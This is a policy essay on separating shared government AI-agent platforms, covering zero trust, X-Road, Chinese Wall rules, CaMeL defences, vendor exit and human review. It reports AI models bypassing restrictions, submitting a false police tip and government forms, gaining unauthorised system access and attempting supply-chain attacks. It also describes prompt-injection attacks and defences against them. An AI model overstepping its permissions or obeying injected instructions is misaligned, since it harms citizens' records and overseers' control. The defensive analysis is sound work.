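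Even so, the results weaken the assumption that access controls hold, which the count of 1,500 pairings relies on. A list of permissions describes what an agent is allowed to do, but if the model can find routes that a network's designers didn't know about, the agent may be able to do more than the list describes.

AI capabilities are also growing fast enough to make reviews go out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

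### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

A highly capable model is less worrying if it reliably keeps to its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described cases in which Claude did not. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or a fee to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

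During a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was recorded as spam and never reached detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

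Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. On a shared platform, the restriction might be the boundary between two departments. An agent that can't open a claimant's tax record might take her income from an old housing file and finish the claim with that, and the clerk would see a completed case.

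All of this happened in tests or in Anthropic's internal use, not in a government's system, and Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out names and some details to protect the organisations involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four other cases that Anthropic considers much more severe, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

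The search for those incidents suggests that such behaviour is hard to find. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but did not include those containing the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. Few government departments could run a similar search.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the October cases by changing its training and cutting off live web access for its internal tests. A government can't copy the second precaution as easily, because an agent that processes claims has to work with real records.

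### Whether better models solve the problem

Supporters of quick upgrades can answer that newer models follow instructions more reliably, so delaying them makes agencies less safe. There is decent evidence for this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for the model on one measure, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a test of destructive actions during coding work, Mythos Preview took such actions 18 to 25% of the time, compared with 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6. These rates were high partly because the testers had written the start of the models' output.

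Even a very low incident rate can produce many incidents on a large platform. Anthropic found through monitoring that its model Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. If a government's agents produced a million outputs a day, that rate could mean up to 100 such cases daily.

Newer models also don't improve in every respect. In September 2026 AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had praised the same model for "respecting task boundaries", according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both could be right if the model behaves better on everyday work and worse in the situations AISI simulated. An agency would have to test the behaviour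 it cares about rather than assume that a newer model behaves better.

Making a model follow instructions more reliably doesn't solve the confused deputy problem either. If the housing clerk asks the agent to correct an address everywhere, a more obedient model will more reliably use its own permissions to change the electoral register, which the clerk has no authority to edit.

Supporters of quick upgrades have a stronger argument about delay. According to the compliance company Ignyte, approval of a significant change under FedRAMP's older process could take three to four months. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for its Sonnet model, so an agency that needed four months to approve a successor would have spent about two months with no approved model. It would also have been using older tools than its attackers.

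Reviews also need staff. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts make it "untenable" to keep a person checking the AI's work. An office with those cuts is unlikely to have people free to reapprove a model every few weeks. Its staff might approve models without reviewing them, which would be worse than openly requiring no approval.

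Approval may not always be so slow. In November 2026 Perplexity became the first company to complete FedRAMP's faster process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). If nothing else has changed, agencies can also test a replacement model fairly quickly on their old cases. These should include some in which the right response is to stop and ask for help, because they would show whether the model keeps going when it shouldn't.

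The case against delay is much weaker for connectors, memory and permissions than for model upgrades. An agency that keeps an old model can fall behind attackers, but waiting a month to give an agent write access to another department's ledger gives attackers no advantage. The housing office could move to the newest model this week and keep the same five datasets and three actions.

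## Ways of separating a shared system

Architectural separation divides a system by design so that a fault, an intruder or an order in one part cannot reach the others. People can still undo it, but only by rebuilding part of the system, which takes time and usually leaves evidence. By contrast, if a housing office limits its agent to five datasets and three actions only by policy, the next manager can change those limits with a form.

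A government can separate its agencies' records, their AI agents' credentials, the memory those agents use, its suppliers, and the institutions in charge. Each kind of separation prevents only some failures.

### Records that stay with their owners

Estonian agencies have exchanged records over a system called X-Road since 2001. The tax office, the population register and the other agencies each keep their own database, and X-Road carries data requests and replies between them.

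Suppose a benefits official needs a claimant's address. Each member organisation runs its own gateway, called a Security Server. The benefits system passes the request to its gateway, which signs and encrypts it and sends it directly to the population register's gateway. That gateway checks whether the register's owner has given the benefits system access to the service. If so, the register sends back a signed reply. Both gateways log the exchange with a time-stamp from an outside authority, which proves that the entry existed at that time.

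According to X-Road's technology overview, each data owner decides who may use its services, so joining the network does not automatically give a member access to anyone's data. Owners usually grant access to one information system and not to a whole organisation. The central operator admits members and keeps the list of their identities, but the records never pass through it. According to a document on Interoperable Europe, an EU site about digital public services, the gateways send the operator a hash of their logs, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. If two agencies disagree about a query, an investigator can compare both logs with the fingerprint.

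This works at national scale. The technology company Nortal recorded 1,083 connected organisations and an average of 21 million requests a day over 182 days, or roughly 16 a day for each resident.

No auditor could read that many requests, but citizens can help because they know which agencies they have dealt with. They can log in to the state portal and see what officials have done with their data. *Data tracker*, a page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), explains that each database owner has to build its own link to this service, so citizens see nothing from a register whose owner hasn't built one.

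Storing each agency's records separately limits the damage from a fire as well as from a theft, because a fire in one agency's server room leaves the others' records intact. All members still share some parts, including the gateway software and the list of identities. The operator can also see monitoring data from every member, which could reveal who queries whom and how often.

### Bank statements without a legal basis

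Separate databases did not stop Estonian officials from making queries the law didn't allow. In 2025 the chancellor of justice, Ülle Madise, whose office checks whether the authorities act lawfully, found that agencies had obtained people's banking data through the country's enforcement register without a proper legal basis. Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that the register replaced an older system on 1 January 2024, and that every agency with access to the old system automatically received access to the new one. Over the next 14 months, agencies sent banks tens of thousands of queries, some of which may have been lawful.

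The Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had checked about 2,000 full bank statements although the law gave it access only to basic account information, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. It then suspended such queries. The finance ministry drafted a law to clarify who could see what, but Madise judged the draft unconstitutional too, ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reported.

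The Chancellor of Justice's *Annual Report 2025* explains the legal error. An agency may have access to the register without having the right to request a bank statement in every type of proceeding. The software could check whether an agency had access, but apparently not whether the law allowed the query in that case. An AI agent with the same access could have sent the same queries much faster.

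### Credentials that expire with the task

Least privilege is the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions its job requires. By the 1970s, computer scientists had set out this principle and two supporting rules. A system should refuse access unless someone has granted it, because a wrongly refused user will complain, while wrongly granted access may go unnoticed. It should also check every request rather than rely on its earlier approval of a similar one.

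Zero trust applies these ideas to modern networks. Older networks had strong defences at the outer edge, and anyone who got past them could move around fairly freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards institute NIST, compares this to an airport, where everyone beyond the security checkpoint is trusted. Designers of a zero trust system assume that an attacker is already inside and move the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A "policy decision point" evaluates each request based on who is asking, from what device and sometimes whether the behaviour is unusual. A "policy enforcement point" then opens or blocks the connection. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

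For an agent, this could mean a new credential for every task. When a caseworker starts work on a housing claim, the identity service might issue a credential that lasts ten minutes, covers only that claimant, and allows one query to the tax office and one change to the housing file. An intruder who stole it could misuse one person's records for ten minutes. With a standing credential for a million claimants, the intruder could read all their files until somebody noticed. Because the task credential allows changes only to the housing file, it also prevents the agent from changing the electoral register when a clerk asks it to correct an address "everywhere".

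The credential can also state its purpose. If Estonia's enforcement register had required the type of proceeding with each query, it could have blocked full statements in proceedings where the law didn't permit them. An official could still enter a false purpose, but lying in a signed log is much riskier than using a function the system makes available.

Governments can buy most of what they need to separate a shared system. NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available products.

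However, zero trust adds a new dependency. Rose and colleagues warn that nothing can connect unless the policy engine, the software that decides on access, approves it. An administrator could change its rules by mistake or without permission, or a hosting provider could accidentally take it offline and stop the whole organisation. Rose and colleagues recommend logging every change and running copies in several places. Twenty agencies sharing one policy engine would be well protected from each other's intruders but would have a serious single point of failure. Each agency could run its own engine to avoid this, but that would cost more.

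An agent can still become a confused deputy. Rose and colleagues noted that an attacker might trick it into misusing its own valid credential, which a check on the credential alone would not catch.

### What an agent has already read

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes access rules that depend on what a person has already read, whereas most access rules depend on who is asking. The rules were meant for financial analysts. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor, but may still advise a bank.

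In the Brewer-Nash model, all files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. A new analyst may open any file. After that, the analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset they have already used, or to a conflict class from which they have read nothing. An analyst who has opened Oil Company A's file therefore may not open Oil Company B's.

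A second rule covers writing, because information can leak through a third company's dataset. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and a bank, and another works on Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's dataset, the second analyst can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a dataset only if they cannot read confidential information in any other. The rule exempts information that no longer identifies a company.

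Suppose the government has put Maria's tax, medical and immigration files in one conflict class, and an agent has read part of her tax file. The agent can read the rest of that file but can no longer open the other two. It can open her housing file, which is in a different class, but once it has read both the tax file and the housing file, it can't write to either. A strict version of the model would therefore stop the agent from finishing an ordinary housing claim.

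The tax office could solve this by having its own agent read the record and send the housing agent only an approved answer, such as whether Maria's income is above the limit. The housing agent would never open the tax file, so it could still write to the housing file. Brewer and Nash's exemption requires information to be anonymous, but this answer identifies Maria, so the government would need to add an exception for it and have a law that permits the disclosure.

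It also matters whose reading history the system tracks. Brewer and Nash attach the history to the human user rather than to a combination of user and program, because otherwise someone could open a competitor's file just by switching software. Agents make this kind of workaround easy, since an agent barred from Maria's medical file could start a helper with an empty history, have it read the file and ask for a summary. The history therefore has to cover every agent working on the case and the employee who started them.

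Brewer and Nash also proved that if a conflict class has three datasets, at least three users are needed for every dataset to be read by someone. Extra agents cost much less than extra analysts. An analyst who has read an oil company's plans can't forget them, but an operator can delete an agent's notes and start the next case with a new agent that has no information from the last one.

*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* points out a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof, which is that real conflicts don't fall neatly into classes. For example, a law might forbid combining immigration records with either tax or medical records but allow tax officials to check medical expenses. A government would probably do better to list the forbidden pairs of records.

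### Separate memories

Starting each case afresh helps only if information from earlier cases is no longer accessible. Another security principle from the 1970s is to have users share as few mechanisms as possible, because each one may carry information between them. On an AI platform, these mechanisms include agents' saved notes, caches that store recent answers for reuse, and search indexes.

A search index can show people the contents of a file they aren't allowed to open, even if no one breaches the file's access controls. Suppose the platform indexes documents from both the tax and housing offices. A housing agent searches for Maria's income, and the index returns a passage from a tax letter. The tax office's system never checks the request, because the index has its own copy of the passage.

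Giving each agency its own indexes, caches and notes would prevent these stores from exposing one agency's records to another. Agents at different agencies would also no longer share the kind of file through which cheating spread between agents in Vaid's experiments. This separation would require extra storage and repeated work. Fine-tuned models also need to be kept separate, since a model trained on one agency's records may reproduce parts of them for another.

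### Keeping strangers' text away from the controls

A prompt injection in a stranger's letter can still manipulate an agent that has a narrow credential and a clean memory. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the text an agent reads from the decisions about what it does.

Suppose an official tells the agent to read a claimant's letter, find the date she moved and send a confirmation to the address on file. The work then goes as follows:

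1. A "privileged" model sees only the official's request. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. When a step involves the letter, a second, "quarantined" model reads it and returns the date. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each action, it checks those labels against written policies.

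If the letter contains an order to send the whole file to a stranger, the order may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything or add a step to the program. It could still return a false value, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels exist for this reason. For example, a policy can forbid the agent from sending tax data to any address that came from a letter.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent with no such protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable performance.

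*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from later reruns. With the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. Turning the policies on stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Much of the protection therefore comes from the policies, and each agency would have to write policies strict enough to stop attacks but loose enough to let work continue. Randori, a newer design in the same tests, had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

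Four independently built systems all remained vulnerable to one kind of attack. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice according to its instructions, and an attacker has altered the invoice, the agent pays the attacker. The user authorised the agent to follow the invoice, so there is no forbidden flow of data to block. A government could avoid this by having agents take account numbers from its own register of suppliers instead of from invoices.

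Researchers have since extended CaMeL in several ways. CaMeLoT checks a plan for forbidden steps before it runs, so that the agent is not stopped partway through. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents. Without it, an instruction injected into a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the agent in charge.

Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to protect, and governments may need them for old systems that have no other usable interface. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click, but the privileged model isn't allowed to see it. The design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) plans for every expected screen in advance. It keeps at most 57% of the leading models' performance, and an attacker can still use a misleading screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan.

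*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable security gain from a CaMeL-style control on agents that run computer commands, but it tested an adaptation of only part of CaMeL and doesn't extend the conclusion to the full system. Another control, Progent, was no better and cut the agents' useful work by 64 to 75% on three of four models. A model specially trained to resist injection helped in the same tests. A supplier's statement that its product uses a "CaMeL-style" design is therefore weak evidence of security unless someone has tested that product on work like the agency's.

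### One chip in 800,000 identity cards

Estonia's databases were separate in 2017, but most people signed in to them with the same kind of identity card. About 800,000 of these cards, belonging to more than half the population, had a chip from the German company Infineon that generated secret keys in a flawed way.

Each card has a public key, which includes a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and impersonate the cardholder. Finding them is normally impossible in practice, but the chip saved time by choosing primes that fitted a pattern. Researchers used the pattern to cut the search to about 2³⁴ possibilities, or 17 billion. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that breaking one card would have taken a single processor about 140 years and used about $1,000 of electricity. An attacker with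 many processors could have finished much sooner.

Researchers told the Estonian authorities about the eID card's vulnerability on 30 August 2017. The supplier should have warned them, but RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says that notification from vendors failed. Close to 5,000 public and private services used the card, and most could no longer accept a visit and a handwritten signature instead. According to Cybernetica, replacing every card would have taken at least a year.

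Estonia could repair the cards because the chip also supported a second method of making keys, elliptic curve cryptography, which did not have the flaw. Engineers released an update on 25 October, and the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports technical problems at the start and about 330,000 updated cards a month later. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

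Estonia also had a second way to sign in, Mobile-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card. ERR News' *RIA recommends state officials use Mobile-ID to minimize security risks* reported that the authorities advised officials to get it so that they could keep working if their cards stopped. But only 160,000 people had it by December, and some services accepted only the card. Mobile-ID helped most by having switched to elliptic curves years earlier, which meant that most of the country's software could already handle the new keys.

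A second AI supplier is most useful if it already does some of the work. An agency that sends 100 of its 2,000 daily cases to another company's model will find out whether its connectors, security approval and prompts work there. A contract with a supplier that has never processed a case may be of little use in an emergency. Even a well-tested second model may repeat some of the first one's errors, and it may run on the same cloud host.

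The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)* describes a newer approach to digital identity, used in the Baltic states, that keeps half of a person's key on their phone and the other half on a server. Stealing only one half is not enough to impersonate someone.

### Separate institutions

Institutions can divide control over a platform in a similar way. One runs it, another audits it, and a third can stop it. An official who wanted to misuse the platform would then need help from people who work for another institution.

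Suppose two offices must both approve any new access, and each would wrongly approve 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad requests get through. But either office should be able to stop the platform on its own. If each would fail to respond to 10% of real emergencies, both would fail in only 1%, again assuming independence. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each office has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the platform in a given year, the combined chance is about 2%, which may be too high for a service that pays pensions and has no fallback.

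The Estonian bank case shows the value of an outside auditor. Madise did not run the register or depend on its data, and she identified a problem that the agencies using it had not corrected. But she couldn't order them to stop, so the result depended partly on their willingness to stop. South Korea's data centre agency avoided scrutiny more simply, by turning the fire inspectors away.

Separate institutions may also be less independent than they look. One president may appoint the heads of all three, or the auditor may see only the logs that the operator chooses to provide. X-Road keeps log fingerprints elsewhere, which helps with the second problem because the operator of a database can't change its history without detection.

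### Which separation stops which failure

The ratings in the table are judgements about how much each kind of separation would help by itself, if it worked as designed.

| Failure | Data | Identity and permission | Execution and memory | Model and vendor | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at one data centre | Strong | None | None | Some | None |
| Theft of an agent's credential | Some | Strong | None | None | Some |
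| Instructions hidden in a letter | None | Some | Strong | None | None |
| Same wrong answer in every agency | None | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Unlawful question from a permitted user | Some | Some | None | None | Some |
| Improper order from the platform's operator | Some | Some | None | None | Strong |
| Supplier withdraws its model | None | None | None | Strong | None |

Separating data protects against fire only if the databases are in different buildings. The Daejeon fire affected 709 systems even though they were separate from one another. Adding a second vendor does not protect against an improper order, because the operator can send the same prompt to both vendors' models.

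### Walls inside one vendor's system

Vendors often offer each agency its own "tenant", a section of the vendor's system with its own users, files and settings. All tenants share the same machines and software. This arrangement, called logical separation, can work well to protect an agency from other customers and from intruders who break into another tenant.

Separating tenants on a shared system doesn't protect an agency from the vendor, because the vendor writes and updates the software that keeps the tenants apart. A faulty update can reach all of them at once, and so can a thief with the vendor's own keys, like the group that stole Microsoft's signing key. Separation also doesn't help if the vendor raises its prices, goes bankrupt or obeys an order from its own government to cut off foreign customers.

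If an agency encrypts its stored files and keeps the keys, the vendor can't read them. But a model normally has to process text in readable form, so the text is exposed while the model works on it. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and hide it even from the company that runs the machines, but the agency has to trust the chip's maker instead, as Estonia trusted Infineon. Encryption also doesn't stop the vendor from switching off the service.

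To protect itself from a vendor, an agency has to keep at least a usable copy of its records, its agents' instructions and logs, and its test cases where that vendor can't change or delete them. It also needs another supplier that can run the agents and test cases. A backup in a second tenant of the same vendor's system would protect the agency if its own staff deleted the files by mistake, but it could become inaccessible on the same day as the original if the vendor closed the agency's account.

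## What to require before agents get cross-departmental access

Separate credentials, suppliers and auditors cost money, and few AI agents could do enough harm to justify all three. A government can instead match its requirements to what each agent can do. The table sorts access into four tiers, and each keeps the requirements of the tiers above it.

| Access | Example | Requirements added |
|---|---|---|
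| Reading within one agency | A pensions agent summarises pension files for pensions staff | The agency's usual security and privacy approvals |
| Reading across agencies | A housing agent asks the tax office whether a claimant earns more than the limit | A named legal basis, credentials that expire, logs held outside, new approval after changes |
| Changing records across agencies | An agent updates a claimant's address in three offices | No reading of public input, a drill without the platform, a trial move to another vendor, an outside body that can stop the agent |
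| Actions that cannot be undone | An agent pays out a refund or sends a record to a bank | A check by a person with enough time to find mistakes |

An agent belongs in the highest tier that its permissions allow, even if it rarely uses them. The permissions of any other agent it can start or instruct count too, because otherwise an agent classed as read-only could make changes through another agent.

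An action is reversible only if its effects on people can be undone, not just the change in the software. An official can restart a wrongly stopped pension in a minute, but that won't restore the flat a pensioner lost because she couldn't pay the rent. A paused payment may therefore be reversible for a few days and irreversible after a month. Irreversible actions need the human check even when only one agency is involved.

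Whether an office needs the drill depends on how much it relies on the agent, as well as on what the agent can access. If nobody can decide a claim without the agent, the office should practise working without it, even if the agent is read-only.

### Rules that already exist

US agencies already need more than a security approval for risky uses of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB memo M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud all qualify. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves every output.

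Before such a system goes live, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices.

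The approach has remained in place through one change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both the Biden and the Trump memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the Trump version as more flexible and more agency-driven.

That flexibility is a weakness for shared agents. None of the minimum practices specifically addresses access to another department's records. The memo covers only the AI function, not the information system around it, and the independent reviewer works for the agency under review. As with security approvals, nobody has to assess the 1,350 cross-agency pairings in the earlier example of ten agencies.

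Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. This is sensible within one agency, but when an agent has cross-departmental access, every department whose records are involved should have to agree to the waiver.

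NIST, the US standards institute, has started work on the technical side. In the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. These are the right questions for a shared government agent, but the paper does not answer them.

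The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, although its frameworks often influence purchasing standards. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government did not yet have a unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, PYMNTS, 2026).

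The European Union's AI Act would go further. It treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, except for some narrow procedural tasks. A public body that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, register the use and assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

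Britain relies more on guidance. The government's 2025 *AI Playbook* asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is not law. Data protection law does bind departments. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has defined a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

### Before an agent reads another agency's records

Naming a legal basis for each data flow protects against scope creep. The agency records which law allows one office to make a particular query to another, and for what purpose, and the software rejects any request without such a record. To test this, an outside lawyer can pick 20 queries at random from the log and check whether the law named for each one permits it. Estonia's enforcement register would probably have failed this test, because it checked only whether an agency had access.

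Writing down the statute that permits each data flow would mostly take lawyers' time. If ten agencies have five datasets each and every dataset could go to the nine other agencies, there are 450 possible flows. Reviewing them all at two days each would keep four lawyers busy for a year. Most of those flows would never be needed, so the actual work should be much less. The best objection is that officials can nearly always find a broad statute to cite, as the SAVE case shows. A written citation would still give a court or an auditor something specific to examine before the agent has run for years, though it wouldn't settle whether the use is lawful.

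An agent should access another agency's records with a credential that expires when the task ends, rather than a standing one, so that a stolen credential does less damage. Testers should confirm that yesterday's credential fails today and that a fresh one fails on a different person's record.

NIST also recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates the agent. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting access tokens. It covers how agencies and cloud providers issue, check and revoke them, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

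Short-lived credentials are hard to add to old systems that accept only a fixed password, and they make every task depend on the identity service. Overnight work on thousands of cases needs a longer-lasting credential, but it doesn't need a broad one, because the identity service can limit it to that night's list of cases.

Logs need to be stored where neither the vendor nor the platform's operator controls them, since either might want to hide a mistake. To test this, the operator tries to delete a dummy entry, and an outside auditor has to notice the attempt. The auditor also picks one decision and tries to reconstruct it from the logs alone, including the instructions and model version in use at the time.

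Governments already regulate what agencies keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. OMB also replaced its 2021 rules on security logs this year, presenting the change as a way to cut red tape, according to CyberScoop. But an agency can keep every required record and still be the only body able to alter them. The serious objection to having an outside body hold the logs is that a full copy would be a central store of personal data. The outside body can avoid this by keeping only fingerprints of the logs, as Estonia's operator does, while each agency keeps the contents.

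Requiring new approval after a change prevents agents from gradually gaining capabilities that no one approved. M-25-21 already requires part of this. Agencies must plan how they will reassess a system after a "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A new connector to another department's ledger would usually qualify. An auditor can test compliance by comparing the live system's models, connectors and permissions with those in the last approval, and any difference counts as a failure.

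Approvals can delay better models, so a new model should need only a quick test on past cases. A new connector or permission should need a new decision from every agency whose data or actions it could combine with. Those decisions could take weeks.

### Before an agent changes another agency's records

No agent should both read text from the public and change records across agencies, because instructions hidden in the text could alter what the agent does (prompt injection). One agent can read a letter and pass a few fixed fields, such as a date and a reference number, to a second agent that makes the change. No free text should pass between them, because it could contain a hidden instruction. To test this separation, the government sends letters containing hidden instructions through the ordinary public channel and checks whether any other office's records change.

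This separation makes agents less useful, since much of what people write doesn't fit into fixed fields. A claimant may write that she has moved out but her son still lives in the home. Such cases would go to a clerk, which takes staff time. The separation also won't catch a false date in the right field, so the second agent still has to check the facts against a trusted record. There seems to be no binding rule of this kind for governments, and Booth and colleagues list how to prevent prompt injection among their open questions.

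A timed drill without the platform shows whether an office could keep working through an outage. Managers switch the agent off for a day and count how many cases staff complete, how much the backlog grows and whether urgent cases are finished in time. South Korea's new recovery times show how a government could set a time limit for each service. The best objection is that a drill delays people's claims. An office can reduce the harm by starting with one team and exempting urgent cases, but it shouldn't exempt so many cases that the drill becomes easy.

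Moving to another vendor also needs practice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial firms to have documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plans for services that support critical functions. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. Contracts for these services must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

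DORA also requires firms to consider concentration risk before they sign a contract. A firm must check whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already depends on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical work. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. It may still choose the dominant supplier.

None of this binds a ministry, and DORA sets no deadline for a move. A government could set one, for example by requiring the operator to run five important workflows on another vendor's system within ten working days and compare the results. At the $100,000 per workflow in the earlier example, rebuilding them would cost $500,000, plus $3 million for security approval if the second system had none. A small agency can reasonably object that it couldn't afford this, but the operator of a shared platform could run the test once for all its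 agencies, which is a good argument for pooling.

A separate body should be able to stop the agent, in case the operator is unwilling to do so or gave the improper order itself. EU data protection authorities can already ban a public body from processing personal data, but DORA gives its lead overseers of critical technology suppliers mostly indirect power. They can fine a supplier for not complying with demands for information, inspections or progress reports, but not for rejecting their recommendations. The fines can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months, which is about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier's service.

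The body tests a stop power by ordering a stop without warning while an observer measures how long the agent keeps changing records. The strongest objection to this power is that unelected officials could halt pensions by mistake or for political reasons. The law could let them stop only the agent's changes, so that existing payments continue. It could also let a minister restart the agent if the minister does so publicly and gives reasons.

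| Requirement | Is it already binding somewhere? |
|---|---|
| Named legal basis for each data flow | Yes for personal data in the EU; partly in the US, through the Privacy Act |
| No standing cross-agency credentials | NIST guidance points this way but is not binding |
| Logs held outside vendor and operator | Some laws require agencies to keep logs, but not to place them elsewhere |
| New approval after a change | Partly, through M-25-21's rule on significant modifications |
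| No agent that reads public input and writes across agencies | Apparently not |
| Timed drill without the platform | Partly, for critical services under DORA |
| Timed move to another vendor | EU financial firms must test exit plans, with no fixed time |
| Stop power held by a separate body | Yes for personal data in the EU |

### How much a person can check

M-25-21 and the AI Act both require human oversight, but neither sets how long a person must spend on a case, so an agency could formally comply with a reviewer who approves everything. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" after staff cuts, would instead give agents "minimal privileges" and monitor the networks continuously, according to Will. He would let agents run alone only in an agency with a strong risk framework and well-protected networks. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection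 favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

Rojas is probably right that nobody can check everything. Suppose a reviewer spends six hours a day checking cases, and the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, as in the office that went from 100 clerks to ten.

| Time per check | Checks per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed for 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
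| 10 seconds | 2,160 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 360 | 6 |
| 6 minutes | 60 | 34 |
| 18 minutes | 20 | 100 |

A reviewer can read the agent's summary and click "approve" in ten seconds. Opening the original documents and comparing the main facts might take six minutes. Deciding the case afresh takes 18 minutes at the old clerks' pace, so doing this for every case would need all 100 clerks back. The ten who remain would have 1.8 minutes per case if they did nothing else.

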